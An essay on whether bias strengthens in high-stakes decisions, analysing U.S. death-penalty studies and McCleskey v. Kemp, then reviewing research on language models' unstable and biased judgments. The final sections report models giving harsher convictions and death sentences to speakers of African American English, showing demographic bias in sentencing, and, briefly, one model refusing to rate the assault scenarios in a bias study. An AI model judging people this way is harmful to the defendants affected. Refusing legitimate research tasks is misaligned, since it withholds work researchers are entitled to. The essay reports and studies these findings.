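There was no such link when the victim was Black. In 118 of those cases, 45% of the more stereotypical-looking men were sentenced to death, compared with 46.6% of the others. Eberhardt's team had included extra death sentences in this group to bring the overall rate close to that of the white-victim cases, so a shortage of death sentences can't explain why the link was absent. The team suggests that a killing across racial lines leads jurors to think about race, and that they then treat a defendant's appearance as a cue to what he deserves.

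This contrast doesn't show that appearance matters more in graver cases. Before the extra sampling, juries had imposed death in 41% of the white-victim cases and 27% of the Black-victim ones, but treating the victim's race as a measure of how grave a murder is would repeat the prejudice under study. The data therefore show an effect at one level of gravity, but not whether it grows as cases become graver. Eberhardt and colleagues also cite research on ordinary felonies, in which the men with the most stereotypically Black features served up to eight months longer than those with the least. Appearance evidently matters in lesser cases too, and there is no common unit for comparing eight months in prison with a 33-point difference in the chance of a death sentence.

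Wilson and Rule studied 742 convicted murderers in Florida for *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (2015). The less trustworthy a man's face looked, the more likely he was to have been sentenced to death rather than life in prison. They found the same link among people who were sentenced to death or prison and later exonerated, which makes it harder to argue that the faces simply revealed who was dangerous.

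This study also measures bias only where the stakes are high. The Florida murderers received different sentences, but the study has no group for whom less was at stake. To test whether bias changes with the stakes, Wilson and Rule would also have needed the faces of burglars, and some way to compare a burglar's extra months in prison with a murderer's death sentence. They drew a more modest conclusion, which the Death Penalty Information Center quotes in *Untrustworthy Faces Increase Likelihood of Death Sentence*, that facial biases "leak into what should be the most reflective and careful decision." If so, high stakes don't eliminate bias completely, which counts against the strongest version of the liberation hypothesis.

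The link is less secure than the size of the Florida sample suggests, and it is safer to treat it as open to dispute. Wilson and Rule (2016), in *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, found it again among murderers in Arkansas, but they were replicating their own finding. Other work has gone back to the original photographs. *Facial Trustworthiness and Criminal Sentencing* (2020), a published comment on the Florida study, describes several attempts to replicate its finding.

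The Arkansas results also raise a question about the Philadelphia finding. Volunteers who saw only photographs assigned hypothetical sentences that matched the real ones. Perceived trustworthiness, rather than how African the faces looked, accounted for the match. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Eberhardt's team found their effect only for Black men who had killed white people, and it could easily go undetected in a broader group of prisoners.

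### From death sentence to execution

Most death sentences in the United States never lead to an execution, so racial disparities could also grow after sentencing. Phillips and Marceau, in *Whom the State Kills* (2020), used the Georgia murder cases from the 1970s that David Baldus and his colleagues had collected and that the Supreme Court considered in *McCleskey v. Kemp*. They traced all 127 defendants who had been sentenced to death. Georgia had executed 24 of them, 95 had won relief, and the other 8 cases had ended mostly because the prisoner died of natural causes.

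Georgia executed 22 of the 99 people sentenced to death whose victims were white and 2 of the 20 whose victims were Black. Among everyone convicted of a killing, it executed 2.26% of those whose victims were white and 0.13% of those whose victims were Black, a seventeenfold difference. Phillips and Marceau conclude that appeals and clemency increase the disparity that begins at sentencing.

They are right about the cumulative gap. But that gap widens whenever a later stage has a disparity in the same direction as an earlier one, even a smaller disparity. Death sentences were about eight times as frequent in white-victim cases as in Black-victim cases, and executions of the condemned were a little over twice as frequent, so executions overall were roughly seventeen times as frequent. To see whether the disparity grows from one stage to the next, one has to compare the stages separately. The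 next table does this with odds ratios. The odds of execution are the number of condemned defendants the state executed divided by the number it did not. The ratio compares those odds for killers of white and Black victims, after adjustment for other factors.

| How William Hance's case is classified | Odds ratio for a death sentence | Odds ratio for execution after a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
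| Black victim | 4.25 | 2.19 |
| White victim | 4.95 | 4.93 |

The rows differ only in how they classify William Hance, whom Georgia executed for murdering a Black woman. A military court also convicted him of murdering a white woman. Under either classification, the disparity is no larger at execution than at sentencing. The comparison is rough because the sentencing figures are adjusted for about 40 factors and the execution figures only for the number of legally defined aggravating factors. Phillips and Marceau could not reliably adjust for many factors at once with only 24 executions.

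Two more executions in Black-victim cases would have brought the rates among the condemned to 20% and 22%. Phillips and Marceau argue that tests of statistical significance don't apply because their data cover every condemned defendant, not a sample. That is reasonable for describing what Georgia did, but judging whether the process tends to spare the killers of Black victims still requires asking how easily two cases could have gone the other way.

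A later stage is also a doubtful stand-in for higher stakes, because the jury has already been asked whether a man should die. Only about a fifth of these death sentences ended in execution, so a judge who rejects a final appeal does decide the man's fate more directly than the jurors did. But the judge is a different kind of decision-maker and usually has a different question to answer, whether the trial was lawful. Phillips and Marceau also point out that relief on appeal typically means only a retrial under the same procedures. Some of what looks like bias in the later stage may therefore come from a second prosecutor and a second jury, since a defendant can be sentenced to death again at retrial, as Hance was.

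Researchers also don't consistently find more racial disparity at later stages. Phillips and Marceau describe a study of 1,018 men condemned in Texas that found no racial disparity in either relief or execution, although 350 of the men were still on death row when it ended. Earlier in the process, where the jury's decision is closer to an execution than the prosecutor's, the pattern varies by place. According to Williams and colleagues, Baldus's research showed that the victim's race mattered more to prosecutors than to juries in Georgia, but that in Philadelphia it affected juries and not prosecutors.

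## The view that bias follows close calls rather than severity

The Georgia murder cases that David Baldus collected are also the main evidence for the third answer, that bias depends on how close a decision is, regardless of how serious it is. Baldus, a law professor, worked with the statistician George Woodworth and another law professor, Charles Pulaski. Their larger study covered 2,484 people convicted in Georgia of murder or voluntary manslaughter for killings from 1973 on, and they recorded hundreds of facts about a sample of 1,066.

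Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer during a furniture store robbery, used the results to challenge his sentence. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987; opinions reproduced on FindLaw). The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the statistics were valid, but held that they did not prove discrimination in McCleskey's case.

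### Georgia's mid-range cases

Before any adjustment, 11% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 1% of those with Black victims. The white-victim murders were also more aggravated on average, which means they more often involved facts that legally make a murder more serious, such as an accompanying robbery. To compare similar cases, Baldus took roughly the 500 most aggravated ones and ranked them in eight levels, using an index built from facts other than race.

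None of the 88 defendants at the two lowest levels received a death sentence, while 88% of the 58 at the highest level did. Among the 326 cases in the five levels between, the rate was 20%. Baldus testified that in the very worst cases "the race effects go away," and that they appear in the mid-range, where prosecutors and jurors have a real choice. According to the mid-range figures the Court quoted, 34.4% of white-victim cases and 14.4% of Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence.

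The rates below come from a more detailed breakdown for Black defendants that McCleskey's lawyers gave in *McCleskey v. Zant Brief for Petitioners Post-Hearing Memorandum of Law* (Stroup, Boger and colleagues, 1983).

| Level of aggravation | Death sentences, white victim | Death sentences, Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% (3 of 10) | 11% (2 of 18) |
| 4 | 23% (3 of 13) | 0% (0 of 15) |
| 5 | 35% (9 of 26) | 17% (2 of 12) |
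| 6 | 38% (3 of 8) | 5% (1 of 20) |
| 7 | 64% (9 of 14) | 39% (5 of 13) |

The gap is in the same direction at every level, but the counts are small. Baldus placed McCleskey at level 5, where one more death sentence among the 12 Black-victim cases would have cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 10.

The table also suggests where the mid-range figures came from. The five rates in the Black-victim column average exactly 14.4%, so the figures probably describe Black defendants only, a limit the justices did not mention. The white-victim column averages 38%, not the reported 34.4%. Someone may have misread the last rate, 64%, as 46%, which would give exactly 34.4%. If so, the error slightly understated the gap.

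### What the figure of 4.3 measures

The study's best-known number is 4.3. The majority wrote that, after adjustment for 39 nonracial factors, defendants with white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence. Taken literally, this is wrong, because 4.3 is a ratio of odds, not of rates. Stroup and colleagues list the exhibit behind this number among the results of logistic regression, which yields what they call a "death odds multiplier." In a brief for a group of social scientists, in *Motions to File Amicus Briefs in Support of Petitioner Warren McCleskey*, Finkelstein and Richman (1985) likewise wrote that a white victim multiplied the odds by 4.3.

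If a defendant with a Black victim has a 50% chance of a death sentence, the odds are 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives a chance of 81%, or 1.6 times as high. Treating 4.3 as a ratio of rates would give 215%, which is impossible. The two ratios nearly agree when the chance is very low, so confusing them matters most in cases where a death sentence is a serious possibility. For the mid-range as a whole, *McCleskey v. Kemp* (Bendremer, Bramnick and colleagues, 1986) gives the ratio of rates as 2.4.

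The federal appeals court had made a mistake in the other direction. In another of Baldus's models, having a white victim raised the chance of a death sentence by an average of six percentage points, and the court took this to mean that a death sentence was 6% more likely. Finkelstein and Richman point out that an increase of six points takes a rate of 5% to 11%, which more than doubles the risk.

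### The trial judge's objections

The Supreme Court never decided whether the study was sound, though the trial judge had found that it was not. In *McCleskey v. Zant*, Forrester (1984) objected to the data, the fit of the models, and the comparison between white-victim and Black-victim cases.

The researchers had coded each case from official files, which were often brief. Coders marked an average of 33 items per questionnaire as unknown, and the analysis treated these as absent. Forrester found this odd, since the coders used that mark only when something in the file hinted that the fact might be present. The two Georgia studies also shared 361 cases, and their recorded numbers of earlier felonies differed in a third of those cases.

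Baldus replied that a prosecutor or juror cannot act on a fact that nobody knows. He also recoded the unknowns in the way least favorable to his own conclusion, which reduced the effect of the victim's race from seven points to five in one analysis. Forrester answered that Baldus had tried this only on his smaller models. Woodworth argued that coding errors could create a racial gap only if they were systematic, but random errors could create one too. White-victim murders were worse on average, and if the researchers measured aggravation imprecisely, their adjustment would have removed only part of that difference and left the rest looking like an effect of race.

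Forrester's complaint about fit is weaker. The largest model, with 230 factors, explained a little under half of the variation in outcomes, and he concluded that it "does not predict the outcome in half of the cases." This confuses the share of variation explained with the share of cases predicted correctly. If a hundred defendants each have a 20% chance of a death sentence, even someone who knows that chance exactly can't say which of them will receive one. A model of a system with many close calls will therefore fit badly even if its probabilities are right.

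His most serious objection was that the victim's race might be a proxy for some other factor. The state's expert compared white-victim and Black-victim murders that shared one aggravating factor. Of the 25 other aggravating circumstances that were significantly more common in one group, 23 were more common in the white-victim murders. Finkelstein and Richman reply that such overlap among measured factors makes an estimate less precise without biasing it, and that no overlooked factor is likely to be powerful enough to explain a doubled rate of death sentences. They are right about the measured factors, but whether 230 factors capture everything important is a matter of judgment. The average effect fell from six points to four when Baldus added 20 more factors and took account of appeals.

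Forrester also noted that neither study found a significant effect of the victim's race on juries. For prosecutors deciding whether to seek death after a conviction, the estimated effects were 21 points in one study and 12 in the other. Only the 12-point effect was statistically significant, and Forrester dismissed it because that study didn't measure the strength of the evidence. That seems harsh, because every defendant in the study had already been convicted of murder. Prosecutors may therefore have made most of the close calls in Georgia.

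### The same pattern in Philadelphia

Baldus and Woodworth later found a similar pattern in Philadelphia cases from 1983 to 1993, where the defendant's race had the clearest effect. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in Black and White*, being Black multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 3.9 after adjustment for differences between cases.

They again sorted the cases into eight levels of severity. At the lowest and highest levels, they found little or no difference between Black and other defendants. At level 5, 25% of Black defendants received death sentences, against 5% of other defendants. The gap was 11 percentage points at level 4 and 15 at level 6. Finding a gap at the middle levels in a second location makes it less likely that the Georgia result was due to chance, although the two studies shared lead researchers and methods.

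### A model of a close call

A simple model of a yes-or-no decision produces this pattern without any change in the strength of the bias. Let *x* be the total weight of the relevant facts, and let *t* be the threshold that this weight must pass for the harsher outcome. An irrelevant factor *z* equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and when present it adds a pull of *b*. The total also varies by a random amount *e*, since jurors differ and the same person may judge differently on another day. The harsher outcome follows when

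*x* + *bz* + *e* > *t*.

Suppose that *e* follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with a spread of *k*. The chance that *e* exceeds any value *u* is then 1/(1 + exp(*u*/*k*)). Here *e* has to exceed *t* − *x* − *bz*, so the chance of the harsher outcome is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* + *bz* − *t*)/*k*)).

With a pull of *b* = 0.5 and noise of *k* = 1, the irrelevant factor raises the chance of the harsher outcome by 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%, when the facts put a case exactly at the threshold (*x* = *t*). In a clear case for the harsher outcome, at *x* = *t* + 3, it adds only 2 points, because the chance was already 95%. In a clear case for leniency, at *x* = *t* − 3, it adds 3 points.

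Severity raises *x*, because graver facts weigh more, but it doesn't change the pull *b*. If all of a court's cases lie below the threshold, the graver ones are closer calls, so the irrelevant factor has more influence as severity rises. If they all lie above it, the graver ones are clearer, so the factor's influence falls. If they lie on both sides, its influence rises and then falls, as in Georgia and Philadelphia.

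But the mid-range pattern doesn't prove that race is responsible. If white-victim murders were slightly worse in some way that Baldus hadn't measured, that would add a little to *x*, which has the same effect in the formula as adding a little through *bz*. This would change few outcomes at the extremes and many in the middle, so the pattern doesn't answer Forrester's objection about unmeasured differences.

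### Three ways influence can grow

A finding that race matters more in grave cases than in minor ones could have any of three explanations. The grave cases may be closer calls, as above. The bias itself may be stronger (a larger *b*), which is true amplification. Or the decisions may be noisier (a larger *k*). The next table starts from a minor case well below the threshold and changes one thing at a time.

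| Case | Chance without the factor | Chance with it | Gap, in points | Odds multiplied by | Repeat-run variation without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor case (*x* = *t* − 3, *b* = 0.5, *k* = 1) | 5% | 8% | 3 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Grave case, closer call (*x* = *t*) | 50% | 62% | 12 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Grave case, stronger pull (*b* = 1.4) | 5% | 17% | 12 | 4.1 | 9% |
| Grave case, more noise (*k* = 2) | 18% | 22% | 4 | 1.3 | 30% |

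A closer call and a stronger pull produce the same 12-point gap, so the gap alone can't show whether severity has made the decision-maker more biased. If the noise stays the same, the change in odds distinguishes the two cases. The factor multiplies the odds by exp(*b*/*k*), which doesn't depend on *x*, so the multiplier stays at 1.6 when the call becomes closer but rises to 4.1 when the pull grows.

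Doubling the noise slightly widens the gap in this clear case because it makes the outcome less certain, but at the threshold it would halve the gap, from 12 points to 6. It lowers the odds multiplier in both cases.

The multiplier depends on *b* divided by *k*, so it would also rise if the pull stayed the same and the noise fell. To distinguish this from amplification, a researcher can look at a relevant fact, such as a criminal record, that should carry the same weight in both sets of cases. Less noise would increase the odds multipliers for both race and the record, while amplification would increase only the multiplier for race.

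Bias can therefore appear to grow when measured in percentage points but not in odds, or the reverse. In the earlier example, race added ten points in both the clear case (2% to 12%) and the close one (45% to 55%), but it multiplied the odds by 6.7 in the clear case and by only 1.5 in the close one. The two measures also differ in real data from Philadelphia, where the odds multiplier was a large 3.9 but the average death-sentencing rates after adjustment were 18% for Black defendants and 13% for others, probably because most cases were too far from the threshold for race to change the outcome.

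Percentage points are the better measure of harm because they reflect how many people receive a different sentence. To judge whether the pull has changed, it is better to use odds, but only if the logistic curve describes the decisions reasonably well. Woodworth testified that the curve closely matched the Georgia data, whereas the simpler method, which assumes the same effect in percentage points for every case, matched it poorly.

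### What the model explains about sentencing, and what it doesn't

The model could reconcile the conflicting studies of ordinary and capital sentencing. A serious crime such as armed robbery is far above the threshold for prison, but a murder may still be near the threshold for the death penalty. As severity increased, race would then have less influence on whether judges imprison people and more influence on whether juries sentence them to death, even if the underlying bias were the same. This is an inference from the model, and none of those studies was designed to test it.

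Several findings fit this view. In Detroit, race affected the decision to imprison mainly in less serious cases. In South Carolina, Hester and Hartman found that race stopped affecting that decision for people with long records. The best support is Farrell and Givelber's finding that the trial judge's rating of how close a case was, not the severity of the charge, predicted when juries acquitted against the judge's view.

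That kind of independent rating is important because the claim that bias appears in close cases can become circular. At Georgia's two lowest levels, nobody received a death sentence, so no racial gap was possible there, whatever prosecutors and jurors felt. Baldus's index left race out, but he chose and weighted its factors by how well they predicted death sentences. A rate near zero or 100% always leaves little room for a gap. The model involves a stronger claim, that the odds multiplier stays the same from level to level.

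In a rough check using the rates for Black defendants, a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 3.4 at level 3, 2.6 at level 5, 11.4 at level 6 and 2.9 at level 7. (Level 4 has no multiplier because none of its Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence.) Three of these are close to each other, and the level 6 figure depends on a single death sentence among 20 Black-victim cases. The results are compatible with a constant effect across levels, but the samples are too small to rule out a changing one.

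Georgia's highest level is harder to explain. If a white-victim case there had a 90% chance of death, and the victim's race multiplied the odds by 4.3 as it did overall, a matching Black-victim case would have a 68% chance. That 22-point gap would be as large as the one in the mid-range, yet Baldus testified that the race effects went away. Perhaps the average of 88% combines many cases in which death was almost certain with a few in which the sentence was uncertain, or perhaps there were too few Black-victim cases at that level to reveal a gap. Or perhaps race did affect the odds less in the worst murders, as the liberation hypothesis predicts.

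A constant pull also cannot change direction, but the effect of race appeared to reverse between lesser and graver crimes in South Carolina's prison terms and between milder and worse murders in North Carolina's capital trials. Both reversals may be artifacts of earlier decisions by prosecutors, but the model does not predict them. The model also does not directly apply to the length of a prison term, which isn't a yes-or-no decision.

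The most direct evidence against this view comes from the triple-murder experiment, in which a possible death sentence widened the racial gap in convictions from 1 percentage point to 25. The overall conviction rate barely changed, so the case was roughly equally close under both maximum penalties. Being Black multiplied a defendant's odds of conviction by about 1.05 without a possible death sentence and by 3.3 with one. The higher stakes appear to have amplified the bias itself, although the small sample makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

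### Justice Stevens's proposal and the majority's reply

Four justices dissented in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, and Justice William Brennan used the liberation hypothesis to explain the mid-range gap. He wrote that in white-victim cases like McCleskey's, 20 of every 34 people condemned to death would not have received that sentence if their victims had been Black. The majority concluded from the same eight levels that Georgia's system separated the cases where a death sentence was highly likely from those where it was highly unlikely, and that some unpredictability in between was an acceptable result of letting juries consider each case individually.

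Justice John Paul Stevens thought Georgia could keep the death penalty if it stopped using it in mid-range cases. The study had identified some extremely serious crimes for which prosecutors consistently sought death, and juries consistently imposed it, whatever the race of the defendant or victim. Stevens argued that limiting the penalty to those crimes would greatly reduce or eliminate the danger of discrimination. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that this limit would be acceptable.

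The majority replied in a footnote that "consistently" is a relative term, and that even with a narrower category, a "borderline area would continue to exist." It also doubted that the proposal could work in practice, because a prosecutor might need a current study like Baldus's of local verdicts to know which murders qualified, and might still have to weigh the evidence and the aggravating facts in each case.

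In the model, adding a pull of 0.5 to every case has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.5. If there are 100 white-victim cases for every unit of *x*, the pull results in 50 more people being condemned, wherever the threshold lies and however noisy the decisions are. Noise spreads those 50 over a wider range of cases without changing their number. The majority was therefore right that moving a border does not remove the bias of the people who apply it.

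But Stevens proposed a legal limit rather than asking juries to raise their own threshold. The limit would rule out the death penalty in mid-range cases, however a prosecutor or jury felt about the victim. The remaining cases would be far above the old threshold, where race seemed to make little difference. New close calls would arise over whether a murder belonged in the permitted category, and race's effect on them would depend on how the law defined that category. Prejudice would have little room to influence decisions under a rule based on the number of people killed, but a great deal under one based on whether the killing was especially cruel.

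Sentencing was not perfectly consistent even at the top level, where about 7 of the 58 defendants avoided a death sentence. If juries became more selective once they saw only the worst murders, some of those cases would become the new close calls, as the majority expected.

As a further remedy, Blackmun wanted guidelines for each decision prosecutors made. The district attorney in McCleskey's county had testified that his office had no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty and left the decision to individual attorneys, who did not have to record their reasons. Guidelines would not have made the cases any less close, but they could have reduced the influence of race at the stage where the Georgia data showed that influence most clearly.

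## How unstable model judgments are in grave matters

Language models allow controlled comparisons that the Georgia records did not. Many researchers have made them, usually on subjects they call high-stakes, such as medical treatment, life savings and criminal sentences. They often find high flip rates, which people usually cite as evidence that models are unreliable when much depends on the answer.

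### The same odds in different words

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice changes when the user mentions the chance of a bad outcome instead of the equivalent chance of a good one. The test, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one scenario, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The user says either that there is a 60% chance this will turn out well or that there is a 40% chance it won't. The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain.

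Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons. About 98% of those changes were to or from "uncertain". Models switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of comparisons. Someone asking about the startup is therefore very unlikely to get opposite advice from the two wordings, but may well get a firm answer from one and not the other.

When a model's answer changed, it was usually more cautious if the user mentioned failure than if the user mentioned success, a pattern chance would not produce. In 1,301 comparisons, a model answered "uncertain" when the user mentioned success and "no" when the user mentioned failure. In another 681, it answered "yes" with success and "uncertain" with failure. Together these make up 92% of all the changes.

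Zhang and colleagues also measured repeat-run variation, using three of the models and more conversational prompts. Two runs of the identical prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a gain version and a loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time. If the wording only moves a model between two neighboring answers, the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions applies, and the 27-point difference is the average squared change in the probability of an answer. If the effect were the same size in every case, the wording would have to change that probability by about 52 percentage points. It seems more likely that the wording determines the answer in roughly a quarter of cases and makes little difference in the rest.

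The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, changed its recommendation 63.3% of the time. The other six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 21.6% to 33.4% of the time. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average would be about 27%.

One could defend some of these changes. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser might take that into account. The prompts also don't specify how bad failure would be, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation may be justified when a prompt leaves out preferences or context. But both versions leave out the same things, so it is hard to see why a model should have enough information to give a definite answer to only one of them.

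Stating both probabilities in one standard sentence reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, while telling the models to look past the wording reduced them only to 22.8%. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the standard sentence makes the gain and loss versions of the prompt identical. Repeat-run variation alone would produce about 6.7%. A developer could still use this method to protect users.

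FrameBench-HPS has no trivial decisions to compare with the serious ones, and some of the serious ones are fairly mild, such as whether to quit a part-time job to study for an exam.

### Emphasis, urgency and vividness

A larger test produced higher flip rates, but they are harder to interpret. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FRAGILE from 24,070 two-way choices, including moral dilemmas, decisions about which patient to treat first, U.S. Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between roles, such as an employee's duties and a friend's expectations. They reworded each choice in up to three ways. One retold the scenario to emphasize a particular value, such as safety or free expression. Another described one option by its immediate effects and the other by its long-term effects. The third made one option more vivid.

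They also had the models judge plain paraphrases, to measure how often a decision changes when the wording changes but the emphasis does not. In each cell below, the first figure is the flip rate for the reworded version and the second is the flip rate for a paraphrase.

| Model | Emphasis on a value | Immediate or long-term effects | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% / 18.0% | 30.2% / 23.3% | 17.4% / 18.5% |
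| Mistral-7B | 36.3% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 8.6% / 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% / 21.5% | 37.9% / 19.8% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Emphasizing a value flipped roughly twice as many. Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, which matches Llama's overall rate. Mistral's was 21.9% and Qwen's was 32.3%.

These rates come close to a worst case, because the rewording always worked against the model's first answer. If a model chose to treat patient A, the next version made patient B's case sound more immediate. FRAGILE therefore measures how easily slanted wording can change a model's choice. Ordinary users would slant their wording in both directions, sometimes reinforcing the first choice.

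The rewording also probably did not always preserve the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate," which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. The highest rates for any subject, between 55% and 79%, came from adding immediate or long-term language to the choice between patients. Doctors are supposed to consider urgency in that choice, so a model that responds to "right now" may be responding to what looks like a relevant fact.

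The three models in the table are small. The effects ranked in the same order in two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which flipped 30.5% and 40.6% of their decisions under value emphasis and 7.3% and 15.8% under vividness. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, flipped 86% of its decisions, at almost the same rate for all three kinds of wording. I would not rely on that figure, because a model that reverses so many two-way choices, even under vivid wording that affected the others much less, probably has a problem reading or labeling the options.

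FRAGILE allows a rough comparison between graver and milder subjects. When the wording emphasized a value, the three small models flipped on an average of 43.5% of Supreme Court cases and 43.5% of everyday role conflicts. The two sets differ in many ways besides gravity, so the equal rates do not show that gravity has no effect, but they give no reason to think that judgments are less stable on graver subjects.

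### Irrelevant passages and the order of arguments

Wording can carry information, so it is debatable whether it counts as an irrelevant factor. Shaw and colleagues ran a cleaner test by putting emotional passages before moral questions. They tried 30 passages, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, on three small models and GPT-4.1, and also tried 30 images.

In ambiguous dilemmas, the passages changed the chance of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The changes were generally smaller in clear cases, as the threshold model predicts, except in one small Llama model. Unpleasant passages lowered that model's chance of choosing the moral option in clear cases by 30 points compared with no passage. Compared with a neutral passage, however, the largest drop for any model was about 9 points, so most of the 30-point drop came from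 adding a passage of any kind rather than from its unpleasantness.

The largest effect in the study was on judgments of everyday situations. Unpleasant passages made Gemma, another small model, 48 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong.

Newer and larger models seem to ignore this kind of distraction. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about moral dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, did not affect the models' final judgments. But reversing the order of the arguments for and against an action changed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. The models gave more weight to whichever argument came last. This effect was significant only when the user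 raised the arguments in separate messages.

Half of those dilemmas were everyday ones, and half were riskier situations an AI agent might face. Order mattered in both. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at the setting that makes a model's output least random, so the 13–22% includes an unknown amount of variation between repeat runs. But the models consistently leaned toward the last argument, so at least part of the 13–22% is a real effect of order.

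A model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes, so a low flip rate isn't always good. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested the effect of adding details that many people think matter morally. For example, the hostages a person could save by killing might be that person's own family. Across 22 models, most of the measured shifts made breaking a moral rule 5 to 15 points more likely. The people surveyed shifted by 8 to 12 points. Some of these details are hard to classify. Favoring one's family is a virtue in a parent but a fault in a judge, so whether a shift is good could depend on the model's role.

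### Tests on sentencing and punishment

The law settles more of these questions. The largest legal test, *LLMs on Trial* by Hu and colleagues, turned 1,100 Chinese court documents into 177,100 versions, each with one extralegal factor changed. The factors covered the defendant, the victim, and the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models then proposed sentences.

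Hu and colleagues found inconsistency and bias across the models, with the strongest biases for demographic factors. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges tended to be more biased, possibly because a model that learns to imitate real sentences also learns the prejudices in them.

They also found that more inconsistent models tended to be less biased. In the threshold model, noise lowers the odds multiplier for race and makes bias harder to detect statistically. A model could therefore have a low bias score because it is fair, or only because its sentencing is erratic.

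Hu and colleagues averaged each factor's effect across minor and serious crimes, so their results can't show whether a factor such as ethnicity has a larger effect for serious crimes.

Before these tests, the best-known evidence on race and punishment in language models came from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024). In a hypothetical trial, models from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 era judged a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In a separate test, the models chose between life and death for a defendant who had committed first-degree murder. They sentenced 27.7% of the speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of the others.

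The gap between dialects is 6.6 percentage points for conviction and 4.9 for death. Because the overall rates differ so much, odds give a fairer comparison. The dialect multiplied the odds of conviction by 1.34 and the odds of a death sentence by 1.30, which is nearly the same. These results show bias in a very grave decision, but no sign that it was stronger than in decisions about guilt. The comparison is only suggestive, because guilt and punishment are different questions and the conviction test did not specify the crime.

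Those models are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues still found demographic bias, while Basu and Chakraborty found no large, general sensitivity to names. The finding about names does not overturn the earlier study. Hofmann and colleagues argued that developers had trained models to avoid open prejudice about race but had left prejudice about dialect in place. Because a name is a fairly open signal of race, a model could show no bias in a test that uses names and still show bias in one that uses dialect.

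### Victims, prestige and the death penalty

A smaller study shows how easily a comparison between a minor and a major harm can mislead. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has harmed them. In the minor case, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. In the major case, a woman meets a man at a party, and he either sexually assaults her or does not. The models rated the student's or the woman's moral character on a nine-point scale.

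| Model | IPad returned | IPad broken | No assault | Assault after she withdrew consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

For three of the four models, the effect looks smaller when the harm is worse, which would fit the liberation hypothesis. But every assault victim received 9.0, the highest possible score, and two of the models had already given 9.0 to the woman who was not assaulted, so their ratings could not rise. The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to rate the assault cases.

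Liu also tested whether prestige affects judgments. In one case, an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified about a defendant's mental state, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. The expert's university changed the average rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with about 1.5 points in earlier research with people. With ten runs of each version, chance could easily produce differences of a few tenths of a point. Yet ratings within models ranged from 3 to 9. This range is more worrying, because resubmitting a capital case could change the answer far more than swapping the expert's university would.

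The employer's prestige had a larger effect. When employees sued for discrimination, the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious employer as against an ordinary one. Human awards differed by a factor of about three. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a prestigious firm is probably richer and courts sometimes consider a defendant's wealth when setting damages.

### Grave cases in which models held steady

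Not all the evidence points to instability. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment previously run with 31 U.S. federal judges. The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. In the earlier experiment, law students had behaved the same way, while judges had done the opposite. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports, however, that the defendant's attributes influenced the human judges only "at the margins."

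This is one model and one case, but it is evidence against the idea that grave stakes always let sympathy or prejudice influence judgment. If an appeal should be decided only on the law, GPT-4o judged better than the judges did. Some judges and scholars think that a good judge also considers fairness to the person in front of her, and on that view the model left out a relevant consideration.

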